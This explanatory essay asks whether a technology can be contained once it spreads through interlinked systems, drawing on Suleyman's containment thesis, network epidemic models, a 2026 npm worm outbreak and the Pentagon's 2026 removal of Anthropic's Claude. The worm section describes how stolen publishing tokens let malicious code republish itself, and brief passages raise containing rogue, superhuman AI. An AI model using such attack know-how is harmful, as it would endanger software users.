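# Can a technology be contained once it has spread through interlinked global systems?

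## What it means to contain a technology already in use

To contain a technology is to keep the ability to limit, withdraw or stop it, or at least to confine the harm it does. This is easiest before anyone has adopted the technology and much harder afterwards. Electricity grids, payment systems, supply chains and software networks now rely on one another across borders, so a product that a few firms adopt in one country may soon be doing necessary work in most others. People disagree about whether anyone can still stop such a product, remove it or make it safe. They disagree partly about facts, such as how fast technologies spread and what people would lose by giving them up, but much of the disagreement arises because they use "containment" to mean several different achievements.

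### Suleyman's definition and his claim

Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind and later became chief executive of Microsoft AI, made the best-known statement of the pessimistic view. *The Coming Wave* (2023), which he wrote with Bhaskar, defines containment as the ability to "monitor, curtail, control, and potentially even close down technologies". In an extract from the book, *Technology's unintended consequences require a "containment" solution. But how?* (2023), Suleyman says this ability is needed at every stage of development and deployment.

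Suleyman later changed how he used the word "containment". In a *Foreign Affairs* essay, *Containment for AI* (2024), he applies it both to the spread of a technology and to its bad effects. He wants to keep AI safe and under control while people go on using it. He does not want to put it in a sealed box, although he thinks that rogue AI malware and engineered pathogens need one. By November 2025 he had narrowed the meaning. *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025) defines "contain" as "secure and control" and applies it to a single very capable AI system. A company might contain its own system in this sense while the technology as a whole was out of control.

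According to Suleyman and Bhaskar, almost every foundational technology gets cheaper and easier to use and eventually spreads everywhere. Interviewed by Heuer (2024) in *AI and society*, Suleyman made the claim without qualification, saying that the whole drift of history is that technology "has never been contained". His favourite example is the printing press. In the 1440s Europe had one, Gutenberg's in Mainz, and fifty years later it had about 1,000. The internal combustion engine spread more slowly at first. Eight years after inventing the first practical automobile in 1885, Carl Benz had sold 69 cars, but a little over a century later the world had more than two billion engines of every size. Captain Brad Worley of the US Air Force, reviewing the book for Strategic Studies Quarterly, reports that Suleyman counts 24 earlier general-purpose technologies (those that, like electricity, many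 industries build on) and that all of them spread across the globe. Attempts to restrict technologies, such as the Ottoman Empire's curbs on printing, failed.

These cases show that some very successful technologies spread very widely, which nobody doubts. They are weaker support for a law, since a technology is called "foundational" largely because it spread. Anything that a government held back early on would never have made the list. The reviewer for Raspberry Pi Magazine calls the examples cherry-picked, and Worley finds the book alarmist. In *AI's Wave* (2024), a review for Issues in Science and Technology, Carl Mitcham and Lukas Fuchs expect professional historians to find the idea that technology arrives in waves simplistic, though they offer no rival count. Governments have withdrawn some products that were in use all over the world, including chlorofluorocarbons, which Suleyman himself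 cites as an invention with unforeseen effects.

### Four meanings of the word

Containing a technology can mean stopping new people from adopting it, or getting existing users to give it up. It can also mean leaving the technology in use but preventing one harmful use of it. For example, pharmacies in many countries sell cold remedies made with pseudoephedrine but limit how much each customer can buy, because the drug is a raw material for methamphetamine. Finally, containment may mean accepting that the technology will sometimes fail, but keeping each failure local.

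Suppose 10,000 firms use the same free software component, a few thousand lines of code that open compressed files. Programmers at each firm copied it into the billing system years ago and have hardly thought about it since. A researcher now discovers that a file damaged in a particular way lets its sender take over the computer that opens it.

The volunteers who maintain the component take it off the public download site. No new firm adopts it and the number of users does not rise above 10,000, so they have completely stopped its spread. Removing it from the firms that already use it is less successful. After a year, 7,000 have replaced it and 3,000 have not. Some of the 3,000 bought their billing system from a supplier and don't know that it contains the component, and others would have to rewrite software that works well. Even these firms may be safe from attack if email providers learn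 to recognise the damaged file and delete it before it arrives. The harmful use would then have ended, even though 3,000 firms still had the component.

Now suppose that one of the 7,000 diligent firms processes card payments for 2,000 shops. It installs the replacement in a hurry, the replacement has an ordinary bug, and for a day none of the shops can take cards. The failure spreads beyond the firm even though there was no attacker and the firm did what everyone asked of it. The reverse is also possible. If every firm kept a manual fallback for its billing, the component could spread to 50,000 firms, with no one able to recall it, and a breakdown might still disrupt each firm for no more than an afternoon.

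Suleyman's evidence is nearly all about spread, which weakens his treatment of nuclear weapons. He accepts them only as a "very partial and uneasy exception" to his rule, citing the thousands of warheads still deployed, the states that want to build their own, and a long list of accidents and close calls. He also grants that arsenals are well below their 1980s peak and that nobody has used the weapons in war since 1945. States have therefore removed some weapons and, for eight decades so far, prevented the use that matters most. Whether nuclear weapons support or undercut his rule depends on which of the four meanings of containment he has in mind.

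### Networks and dependencies

In a network, a node is a member, a link is a connection between two nodes, and a hub is a node with far more links than most. In the invented case, each firm is a node, and the download site is a hub linked to all 10,000 firms.

A dependency is a link between two systems in which one needs the other in order to work. Two firms that exchange email are linked, and an infected attachment can pass between them, but if one firm closes, the other carries on. A shop, by contrast, depends on its payment processor to take card payments. Software can spread over either kind of link, but breakdowns spread mainly along dependencies, so a map of where a technology can spread is a poor guide to where its failures will spread.

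The usual classification of dependencies comes from three researchers who were studying infrastructure such as power, transport and telecommunications. Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly (2001), in *Identifying, Understanding, and Analyzing Critical Infrastructure Interdependencies*, distinguish four classes, and Penn State World Campus reprints their definitions for a course on health care systems:

| Class | What connects the two systems | Example from Rinaldi and colleagues |
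|---|---|---|
| Physical | One needs a material output of the other | A coal-fired power station and the railway that serves it each supply something the other requires |
| Cyber | One needs information that the other transmits | Computerised control systems run the power grid and direct railcars |
| Geographic | Both stand in the same place | A power line and a fibre-optic cable hang under one bridge |
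| Logical | Any other mechanism, often human decisions | Petrol is cheap, so holidaymakers drive and the roads clog |

The classes can overlap, and the geographic one is unusual because the power line and the cable don't need each other; they fail together only if the bridge does. This still counts as an interdependency because Rinaldi and his co-authors define the term broadly, as a two-way relationship in which the state of each infrastructure influences, or is correlated with, the state of the other. CIPedia, an online glossary of infrastructure protection, quotes that definition and adds that mutual dependency in the strict sense seldom occurs. Most dependencies run mainly one way; for example, a shop needs its payment processor far more than the processor needs any one shop.

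Logical dependencies are the easiest to miss. Petit and Lewis (2016), in *Incorporating Logical Dependencies and Interdependencies into Infrastructure Analyses*, complain that analysts treat them as a catch-all for "human factors" and rarely include them in assessments. In one of their examples, political trouble raises the operating risks of one asset, and a second asset faces higher prices as a result. Decisions about containment can spread the same way. If a large bank drops a software supplier after a scare, other banks may drop it too, even with no technical connection between them.

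Under this scheme, whether software creates a cyber dependency depends on where it runs. A firm that sends its files to a supplier's computers for processing has a cyber dependency, and the supplier can end the service at once. A firm that runs its own copy of the program has no such dependency. Because the copy runs without the supplier, it will keep working if the supplier goes bankrupt, but the supplier may also have no way to switch it off. Some AI models run only on their developers' servers, while others are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download, copy and run their trained parameters.

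Dependencies differ in how quickly they pass on trouble. The sociologist Charles Perrow adopted the term "tight coupling" in the theory of accidents he developed after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. In a passage quoted in *When Accidents Are Normal*, he explains it as a mechanical term meaning that there is no slack, buffer or give between two items. *Normal Accidents*, a summary of his book by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, emphasizes that once a tightly coupled process has begun, it has to finish within a certain period. A shop whose till can store card payments and send them the next day is loosely coupled to its processor. If the till refuses every sale that the processor does not approve within seconds, the coupling is tight, and a fault reaches the customer before anyone can step in. Perrow thought that serious accidents were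 bound to happen in systems that are both tightly coupled and complex. *Beyond Normal Accidents*, a paper on a Massachusetts Institute of Technology site, rejects this conclusion as unnecessarily pessimistic.

Systemic risk is the risk that a whole system stops working, rather than just one of its parts. In *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk*, Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues (2025) trace this meaning to early definitions of the term and note that later writers stress how connections amplify small disruptions. Amplification is only one way a whole system can fail, since it can also fail all at once if every part has the same flaw. They also describe a single "global system", made up of the world's economic, social, political and cultural relations and the flows of material that sustain them. Most people live inside this system and rely on it, so its failure would be much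 worse than that of any one grid or bank.

### The case against containment

These terms allow a fairly exact statement of the pessimistic argument. It has five premises:

1. Connected systems spread a technology faster than anyone can respond.
2. Once people rely on a technology, nobody can remove it without harm.
3. Nobody can call back what others have copied.
4. In connected systems, a technology's faults do not stay local.
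5. No authority reaches across the whole system.

Therefore nobody can contain a technology that has spread through such systems.

Premise 1 depends as much on how fast people respond as on how fast the technology spreads. Suleyman expects AI that can carry out complicated tasks by itself to spread "rapidly and irreversibly". He thinks governments must now handle within years, or even months, as much change as once took centuries.

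Premise 2 is about reliance. Suleyman writes that the more powerful a technology is, the more ingrained it becomes in every part of life. Mitcham and Fuchs quote a passage in which he contrasts AI with a single-task technology "stuck in a tiny niche with few dependencies", which he thinks would be much easier to contain. In the invented case, an order to delete the component overnight would stop billing at 10,000 firms. The premise must mean that removing the technology would do more harm than leaving it in place, because people put up with painful withdrawals when the alternative is worse.

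Premise 3 would hold even for a technology that nobody relied on. Suleyman observes that inventors quickly lose control of their inventions, especially when other people copy and adapt them. Thomas Edison meant the phonograph to record people's thoughts and help the blind, but the public wanted music. Software is even harder to control because a copy costs almost nothing to make and its owner can hide it on any computer.

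To support premise 4, the pessimist can cite the 1998 failure of the Galaxy 4 telecommunications satellite and California's long power crisis. Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly use both to show that trouble in one infrastructure affects others. Arnscheidt and colleagues likewise write that a disruption in one part of a complex system can cascade into other parts. Premise 4 is a stronger claim than this, so the pessimist also needs a reason to think that faults usually spread beyond where they start.

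Premise 5 is about who would act. Suleyman rejects the common claim that we can fix technology because we build it, replying that "there is no functional 'we' here". He wrote in 2025 that every laboratory, start-up and government would have to take part in containing AI that far exceeds human ability, and do so permanently. Reviewers for NDU Press (2025), the publishing house of the US National Defense University, think he describes the containment problem correctly but object that he treats the nation-state as the only means of solving it.

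The premises count against different kinds of containment. Premise 1 is a reason to doubt that anyone can stop a technology's spread, premises 2 and 3 concern removal, and premise 4 is that failures will not stay local. None of the five directly concerns preventing a particular harmful use, so the pessimist has to combine premises 3 and 5 to argue that people with their own copies can strip out the safeguards and that no authority can reach them all. As stated, the conclusion rules out all four kinds of containment. But if only premise 4 were false, a technology might be everywhere and impossible to recall, and still do only local damage when it failed.

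## When spread through a network can be stopped

Premise 1 of the pessimistic argument is that connected systems spread a technology faster than anyone can respond. Epidemiologists study the same problem in new diseases, and they begin with the reproduction number, R, the average number of other nodes that each affected node affects. If R is 2, one case leads to two more, then four, and about 1,000 in the tenth round alone. If R is 0.8, 100 cases lead to 80, then 64, and the outbreak ends after about 400 further cases. To stop an outbreak, people therefore have to bring R below 1 and keep it there, but they don't have to prevent every transmission.

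The speed of spread depends on both R and the generation time, which is the interval between one node's infection and the infections it causes. Fraser, Riley and colleagues (2004), in *Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable*, estimate that cases double in roughly ln 2 × T / (R − 1), where T is the generation time. If R is 3 and T is three days, cases double about once a day. If T is three minutes, as it can be for software, they double about once a minute. Responders have to prevent two thirds of transmissions in both cases, but with the software they have almost no time to do it.

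### Why hubs make spread hard to stop

A standard model of persistent infection treats each node as either healthy or infected. An infected node passes the infection across each of its links at one rate and recovers at another, after which it can be infected again. The transmission rate, λ, is the rate of infection across a link divided by the rate of recovery. If infections last ten days on average and cross a given link about once in 100 days, λ is 0.1.

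When all nodes have about the same number of links, the spreading threshold is one divided by that number. In their 2001 paper *Epidemic dynamics and endemic states in complex networks*, the physicists Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani simulated a network whose nodes had about six links each. Infections died out whenever the spreading rate λ was below 0.164, close to the predicted 0.167.

Few real networks are so even. In a scale-free network, most nodes have a handful of links and a few hubs have an enormous number. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani, in *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks*, a shorter paper from the same year, found that such a network has no threshold at all if it is large enough, so that an infection can persist however weakly it spreads. Their 2002 paper gives the general formula:

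spreading threshold = ⟨k⟩ / ⟨k²⟩

Here ⟨k⟩ is the mean number of links per node and ⟨k²⟩ is the mean of the squared number of links. The square appears because a hub's many links make it more likely to catch the infection and also give it more nodes to infect.

In a network of 1,000 nodes, where 990 have 4 links each and 10 are hubs with 200 links each, the mean number of links is 5.96. The mean of the squares is 415.84, and the hubs account for 400 of that. The threshold is therefore 5.96 / 415.84, or about 0.014. If the same links were spread evenly, it would be about 0.17. An infection with λ of 0.1 would die out in the even network, where R would be about 0.6, but could spread in the network with hubs, where R is about 7.

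The lack of a threshold supports the pessimist less than it seems to, because it holds exactly only for an infinite network. In the kind of scale-free network that the two physicists simulated, with six links per node on average, their approximate formula puts the threshold at about 0.07 for 10,000 nodes and still at about 0.05 for a million. Spread can also persist while few nodes are infected. At a λ of 0.05, only about one node in 400 is infected at any time in their model, even if the network is infinite.

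Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani developed the theory to explain a puzzle about real computer viruses. They examined records of 814 viruses collected between 1996 and 2000. Most disappeared within two months, but those that survived had characteristic lifetimes of six to 14 months and stayed at a low level throughout. Anti-virus software was usually on sale within days or weeks of the first report. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani concluded that a virus's persistence depended more on whether people took precautions than on how soon a cure was available. This is a problem for both premise 1 and its critics, because the software came quickly but people were slow to use it.

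### Protecting the hubs

Suppose somebody can immunise nodes, for example by installing a patch that closes the flaw a worm exploits. If they immunise a randomly chosen fraction g of the nodes, the transmission rate falls to λ(1 − g). In the example, λ is 0.1 and the rate has to fall below 0.014, so they must immunise about 86% of the network. Immunising ten nodes at random would achieve almost nothing, because nine times out of ten the sample would include no hubs.

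Immunising the ten hubs, which are 1% of the nodes, stops the infection, whereas it would otherwise be necessary to immunise 86%. About a third of all link ends belong to the hubs, so each ordinary node loses on average about a third of its four links as a route for infection. This raises the threshold for the remaining network to about 0.33, more than three times the transmission rate, so the infection dies out.

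That example is unusually simple because it divides nodes sharply into hubs and everyone else. In *Immunization of complex networks* (2002), Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani simulated scale-free networks in which the number of links per node varied continuously. At a spreading rate (λ) of 0.25, they had to immunise the best-connected 16% of nodes to end the infection, although their approximate formula predicts about 7%. Random immunisation never ended it in a large enough network. They also tried both methods on a map of part of the internet, with 6,313 nodes and 12,362 links. Immunising a random quarter of the nodes cut the infection by less than half, while immunising a very small number of the best-connected nodes ended it. In a network where all nodes had a similar number of links, however, choosing the best-connected nodes worked no better than choosing at random.

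Protecting the hubs normally requires knowing which nodes they are. *Efficient Immunization Strategies for Computer Networks and Populations* (Cohen, Havlin and ben-Avraham, 2003) proposes a method that works without a map of the network. A health worker or network engineer picks nodes at random, asks each to name a random contact, and immunises that contact. Hubs are more likely to be named because they have more contacts. In the scale-free networks the paper considers, immunising about 25% of nodes this way stops even an infection that crosses every link it can, whereas choosing nodes at random would require immunising nearly all of them. In the 1,000-node example, 150 such nominations would immunise about a tenth of the network and include all ten hubs more than 90% of the time.

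Even this method requires people to answer the question and someone with the authority to immunise those they name. Targeting is so effective because it uses information about the network, but the review *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014) calls it "hardly feasible" in practice because real networks are only partly known. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani thought protecting the internet would require a global organisation to secure a small set of busy routers or domains, but admitted it was not easy to see how such an organisation would operate.

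Parts of a software registry are easier to map than friendships. The Russian report *Новый червь ChainDrop поразил более 400 NPM-пакетов* (2026) counts 1,703 packages that rely directly on a single storage library called keyv, and anyone can look up such a number. But a worm may instead spread through the accounts of people who can publish packages, and a list of popular packages does not show whose stolen password would give access to a hundred other packages.

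### Finding each case in time

Immunisation works best before an outbreak. Once one has begun, the usual response is to find the infected and isolate them. Fraser and colleagues asked when this can succeed. They added a second quantity to R: θ, the share of transmission that happens before a case shows symptoms, or without any symptoms at all. If health workers isolate every visible case perfectly and at once, only this early transmission remains, and R falls to R × θ. The outbreak ends only if that product is below 1, so the condition is

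θ < 1 / R

With an R of 4, isolation can work only if θ, the share of transmission that occurs before detection, is below a quarter. This threshold assumes that health workers isolate every visible case immediately. If they miss a quarter of those cases, a disease with a θ of just 10% still has a reproduction number of about 1.3, so it keeps spreading. Any delay between symptoms and isolation raises θ.

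The SARS outbreak of 2003 was well inside the limit. Fraser and colleagues estimated R at 2 to 4 in Hong Kong and θ at less than 11%, because patients were most infectious some days after falling ill. For pandemic influenza they put θ between 30% and 50%, so isolation alone would fail unless R were below about 2 or 3. In a recent review, *Infectious disease outbreak controllability*, Thompson, Bansal and colleagues likewise explain that Covid-19, unlike SARS, still circulates because people without symptoms cause a substantial share of infections. They add that short generation times make contact tracing less useful, since contacts may have passed the disease on before anyone calls them.

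A computer worm has no symptoms unless its author makes a mistake. Detection means a scanner or a person notices the worm, and isolation means deleting the infected file and cancelling any passwords it has stolen. If copying takes three minutes and isolation takes an hour, a worm can complete 20 generations before it is isolated. Almost all of the transmission from each case will have happened by then, so θ will be close to 1.

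### The ChainDrop worm

On 4 August 2026, a worm called ChainDrop spread through npm, the registry from which JavaScript programmers download shared packages of code. An attacker took over the account of the programmer who maintains the keyv package and published a malicious release through the project's normal process, so the release carried a valid certificate of origin. When a programmer or an automated build server installed it, hidden code searched the machine for credentials. Microsoft found that with a single stolen publishing token, a kind of password for programs, the worm could insert itself into every package the token's owner could publish.

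Likhith (2026), in *ChainDrop npm Worm*, reconstructed the day for the security company StepSecurity:

| Time (UTC) | Minutes after first release | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 09:35 | 0 | Attacker publishes the poisoned version of keyv |
| 09:38 | 3 | Worm publishes a further package by itself |
| 09:40 | 5 | StepSecurity's monitoring begins to flag releases |
| 10:17 | 43 | First public alarm appears |
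| 10:39 | 64 | npm begins to remove poisoned releases |
| about 11:15 | 100 | keyv returns to a clean version |
| 13:20 | 225 | The count reaches 444 packages and 2,212 releases |
| 18:10 | 515 | All 11 packages that the attacker poisoned directly are clean, but at least two others still offer an infected release |

The response was fast. Automated monitoring detected the worm five minutes after the first release, and npm began removing packages little more than an hour after it. Yet according to the times Likhith lists, only about a dozen of the 444 packages were infected when the public alarm was raised. Roughly 350 were infected in or after the minute when npm began its removals. Early detection did not stop the outbreak because, under Fraser's condition, containment depends on how quickly responders isolate each case. Likhith gives the same minute, 10:19, for all 42 infected packages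 belonging to one company, Ornikar, so the worm had apparently finished infecting them before anyone could have warned the company. Deleting an infected release also does not cancel a token that the worm has already stolen.

Contrary to that reasoning, the worm did not keep growing. Integrity360 (2026), another security company, counted 452 packages, eight more than StepSecurity had found by 13:20. The removals must have helped. The worm may also have run short of accounts it could use. It looked for tokens that could publish without a second login check, and the 444 packages belonged to little more than a dozen organisations, so the outbreak was small when measured by accounts rather than packages.

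Its possible reach was much larger. Developers normally download keyv more than 150 million times a week, which averages about 1.5 million downloads in the 100 minutes before npm restored the clean version. An unknown share of those would have been older, clean releases. Unit 42 (2026), Palo Alto Networks' research group, saw the worm run in ten customer environments. It also recorded traffic from victims on four continents within about 19 hours after the attacker switched to a new control address.

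Published counts vary by a factor of three, mostly because some sources count packages and others count versions. A package can have dozens of versions, and SecurityWeek explains that the worm republished many old ones. A TechRadar headline, *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages*, gave the highest figure for packages, but the article quotes the security company Aikido as finding 868 packages and 1,381 versions. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Ongoing npm Supply Chain Attack Affecting Keyv and Related Packages ("Shai-Hulud" Worm)* (2026) refers to over 1,300 package *versions*, which is almost certainly what the headline should have said. The figure of 868 is also doubtful, because HOL's *Keyv Supply Chain Attack* (2026) lists exactly half as many packages, 434, for the same 1,381 versions, so somebody may have counted each package twice. The best estimate is about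 440 or 450 packages. The number of versions is less certain, between 1,400 and 2,250.

Microsoft's recommended remedies include slowing the network down. Programmers can set npm to refuse any release younger than a chosen age. A company that waited 24 hours would not have installed the poisoned keyv, because automated scanners flagged it within minutes and npm withdrew it in under two hours. The wait also delays urgent repairs, so the company needs a way to exempt them. Still, it shows that people can change something premise 1 treats as fixed. They can lower θ by responding faster or by making each copy wait longer before it can make the next.

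### Worms that come back

ChainDrop belongs to a family of worms called Shai-Hulud, the first of which appeared in September 2025. GitHub, which owns npm, wrote in *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025) that this first worm could have led to an "endless stream of attacks" without timely action by the company and volunteers. GitHub was describing its own performance, but the worm did stop. In May 2026 people claiming to belong to a criminal group called TeamPCP published the worm's source code, according to TechRadar, and copycats followed, including ChainDrop.

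Also in May, attackers used a stolen account to publish 639 infected versions of one family of packages in a single hour, and npm halted them quickly. Woollacott (2026), in *Is Shai-Hulud back?*, reports that somebody uploaded the same infected file in four packages in September 2026, after a gap of 111 days. By then npm was holding every new release for five to 15 minutes for an automated scan. The file passed the scan even though security companies had published its digital fingerprint months before.

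An outbreak of four packages is tiny compared with ChainDrop's roughly 440. Whether npm has the worms under control depends on the standard used. Thompson and colleagues distinguish three standards for controlling a disease: eliminating it from a region, keeping R below 1, and keeping serious harm at a tolerable level. npm has not eliminated Shai-Hulud and probably cannot, since anyone who kept a copy can release it again. So far, though, it has kept each release from growing for more than a few hours.

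Older worms had similar histories. WannaCry, which encrypted victims' files and demanded payment, reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries in May 2017, two months after Microsoft had published a patch for the flaw it exploited. Its first wave slowed sharply within a day because a young British researcher registered a web address that he found in its code. The worm had been written to stop if that address answered, a lucky break that defenders can't count on. Conficker, which appeared in November 2008, also exploited a flaw that Microsoft had already patched. It infected millions of computers, and hundreds of thousands still carried it years later, even though an international group of companies and researchers had cut it off from its controllers. As with the viruses of the 1990s, a fix was available long before all users had applied it.

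### Technologies that people choose

Worms are an extreme case because they spread to people who don't want them. A firm that adopts a new payment system or an AI model has usually decided to, often after months of comparing prices and asking what its competitors use. The premise is far less convincing for technologies that people choose to adopt. Even the printing press, Suleyman's favourite example, spread slowly. By his figures, the number of presses doubled only about every five years, so the authorities who failed to stop printing had plenty of time to act.

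Deliberate adoption is also easier to detect. Firms sign contracts, pay invoices and advertise what they have bought, so a regulator can often find users long before most of them have passed the technology on. There are exceptions, such as the companies in the invented case that did not know their billing system contained the faulty component. But θ should generally be much lower for a product on sale than for a hidden worm.

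A technology can be hard to contain because its users are slow to give it up. The models assume that infected nodes recover at a steady rate, and λ rises as recovery slows. Suppose a useful program crosses a given link once in 100 days, like the infection in the worked example, but firms keep it for ten years instead of ten days. Its λ is then about 37, more than 100 times the threshold that remained after protecting all ten hubs. The program spreads no faster than the infection. Its λ is higher only because firms keep it longer, which they do because they want it and may eventually be unable to do without it.

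Immunisation also means something different when a hub wants the technology. A hospital welcomes a patch that keeps out a worm, but a bank that wants a new AI model does not want to be protected from it. To immunise such a hub, somebody has to persuade it not to adopt the technology or forbid it to, which depends on political power as much as on network theory. The mathematics suggests where such an effort would matter most, but it cannot show whether a large bank or cloud company would comply, or whether its customers would simply link to another one.

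Software updates fall between the two cases. The companies that installed the poisoned release of keyv had chosen keyv, probably years before, but had not chosen that release. A legitimate supplier can use the same route to add a feature, such as an AI assistant, to a program that a million people already run, and most of them will have it within days without deciding anything. For technologies that arrive this way, premise 1 is close to true for outsiders, who may have no time to object, but not for the supplier, who can remove the feature with another update as long as users' machines still accept one.

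## Why a technology in wide use is hard to remove

A supplier that can update its program overnight can usually withdraw it just as quickly, but its customers may already have arranged their work around it. Premise 2 is that removing a technology people rely on does more harm than leaving it in place.

David Collingridge, who taught technology policy at Aston University, gave the classic statement of the problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can still change or stop it easily, but they don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow". Control gets harder because people adjust other things to the technology, a process he called entrenchment. Car makers, for instance, designed engines around leaded petrol, so a government that wanted to remove the lead also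 had to consider engines and refineries.

Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would help much, but he did not conclude that control was hopeless. He advised people to prefer technologies whose mistakes could be corrected quickly and cheaply. Staying able to correct mistakes costs money, though. A firm that keeps a second supplier, for example, pays for it every year and may never need it.

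Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, apply similar reasoning to AI in American power grids, transport and communications. They want safeguards now, before reversing course becomes prohibitively expensive, and they expect AI to displace the workers who could step in when it fails. As a precedent they cite utilities, which began connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s and have struggled with cyber threats ever since. But the dilemma also counts against acting early. Pendleton and colleagues concede that some of the risks are still poorly understood, so operators who add safeguards today may be guarding against the wrong failures.

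### How users become locked in

A technology is locked in when it stays in use because leaving it costs more than keeping it, even if a better one exists. The economist W. Brian Arthur set out the standard model in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). In his model, two technologies, A and B, compete for customers who arrive one at a time in random order. Half the customers value A at 10 and B at 7, and the other half value A at 7 and B at 10. Each earlier adopter of a technology adds 1 to its value, because a popular product has more compatible parts and more people who know how to use it.

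At first, all customers pick their own favourite. Suppose that chance brings a run of people who prefer A, so that A has nine users and B has five. The next customer prefers B, but each existing user adds 1 to a technology's value, so A is now worth 7 + 9 = 16 to her and B only 10 + 5 = 15. She takes A, and so does everyone after her. Customers all choose the same technology in this way once either one is more than 3 users ahead. Until then, each customer moves the lead up or down by one, as in a coin-tossing game, and the market settles after only 16 customers on average. If earlier adopters added nothing, the market would split roughly in half and stay that way.

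Arthur's model describes how a technology wins, but extending the example shows why the winner is hard to remove. Suppose 1,000 people use A, almost nobody uses B, and A turns out to have a defect that lowers each user's payoff by 100. A user who originally preferred A now gets 10 + 1,000 − 100 = 910. If she moved to B alone, she would get little more than 7. If all 1,000 moved together, she would get about 1,007. Everyone would gain from moving together, but nobody wants to go first, so how hard A is to remove depends heavily on whether somebody can move all the users at once.

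For years the favourite real-world example of a technology that is hard to remove was the QWERTY keyboard. In 1985 the economic historian Paul David described it as an inferior layout that survived because typists had already learned it. In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis re-examined the evidence and found it weak. The best-known trial in favour of the rival Dvorak layout was a wartime US Navy study in which August Dvorak, who held the patent, was apparently involved. In a 1956 government trial, typists gained no more from retraining on Dvorak's keyboard than from further practice on QWERTY.

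Liebowitz and Margolis make a more general objection in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995). If a better technology is available and everyone would gain by switching, somebody can make money by organising the switch. The owner of the better technology might pay the first few hundred people to move and recover the money from those who follow. They therefore think that avoidable, harmful lock-in is much rarer than other economists had claimed. They accept that accidents can influence which technology wins, and that people may come to regret a choice that was reasonable given what they knew.

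This is a good reply to anyone who thinks markets are full of inferior products, but it is a weaker objection to premise 2. Collingridge's dilemma is about choices that were reasonable at the time and regrettable later, and Liebowitz and Margolis accept that such choices happen. Their remedy also assumes that users suffer from the defect and would pay to escape it. When the harm falls on strangers, as pollution does, the users may have no reason to pay. The remedy also fails when no better product exists, because nobody can profit from organising a move to one.

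### What removal costs

Arthur's model uses one number for everything that makes a technology hard to leave, but in practice there are several obstacles. Somebody has to rebuild each of the technology's interfaces with other systems to suit the replacement. Some dependencies are undocumented, as they were for some firms in the invented case. In fields such as defence and medicine, an authority has to certify the replacement before anyone can use it. Workers may have forgotten how to do the job by hand, and much of what they learned about the old tool's quirks will be useless with a new one. If there is no substitute, users have to give up the work that the technology did.

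### The Pentagon removes Claude

The US Department of Defense ran into nearly all of these difficulties in 2026, when it removed Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic. Claude was then the only model of its kind known to be running on the department's classified networks. Its main task was to sift through large numbers of intelligence reports, according to a source cited in CBS News's *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The department insisted on being able to use the model for all lawful purposes, and the talks broke down.

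On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology (O'Brien and Toropin, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic technology*, 2026). The same day, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he was designating the company a supply-chain risk and gave his department six months to stop using its products. He also declared that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic. Officials later limited the contractor ban to work on defence contracts because the broader ban was so legally doubtful, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026).

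On 6 March Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, told commanders to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, including from systems for nuclear weapons and missile defence. Only she could grant an exemption, and only for critical work with "no viable alternative". Contractors had to certify that they had complied. Franklin Turner, a government contracts lawyer, said most suppliers would find this very hard (Alper, 2026, *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says*). They might not be able to tell, for example, whether their software included open-source code that Anthropic had written. Breaking Defense similarly pointed out that when software companies subcontract to one another, the final customer may not know which products use Claude.

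The hard part of removing Claude from the Pentagon was everything people had built around the model. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, a source close to Palantir, the company that hosted Claude on secure military networks, described replacing the model itself as simple. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, said that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon takes many months. She also worried that staff who had learned to spot Claude's mistakes would keep looking for them and miss the different mistakes its replacement made. Joe Saunders, who runs a government software supplier, estimated in a Reuters report carried by Air Force Times that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months.

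Many users did not want to give up Claude. An official said some staff had gone back to searching large datasets with tools such as Microsoft Excel. Others were delaying on purpose because they were still using Claude to build automated workflows, and developers stood to lose AI agents they had made. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to go slowly, betting that the government and Anthropic would settle before the deadline. Air Force Times reported that contractors faced the same choice between moving quickly to a rival and removing Claude in a way that would let them bring it back.

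The department itself also used up much of the time. Davies reissued her order on 2 April with a new 180-day limit, which moved the deadline from 2 September to 29 September. The Air Force took another seven weeks to issue its own order, which was less than a page long. On 9 July the Air Force Research Laboratory formally told contractors to report every use of Anthropic's products by 1 August and remove them by 1 September. By then 98 of the 180 days had passed, though some contractors had heard earlier.

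Substitutes were available, but few were ready for use. Within hours of the blacklisting, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply models for classified networks. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in mid-March that it would take more than a month even to begin moving operations in Iran to another model (Bloomberg, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026). Tucker's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) reports that the Pentagon did not approve an OpenAI product for unclassified work until 31 August, after months of security testing.

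Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of research and engineering, said on 10 September that "about 90%" of the work on classified systems had moved to other models (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The courts did not stop the removal. A federal judge struck down the designation on 27 August, the day Hegseth's original six months ran out (Weinger, 2026, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*). But the department had also designated Anthropic under a second law, and an appeals court upheld the blacklisting on 25 September (Reuters, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*). In October the department announced that it had finished the removal.

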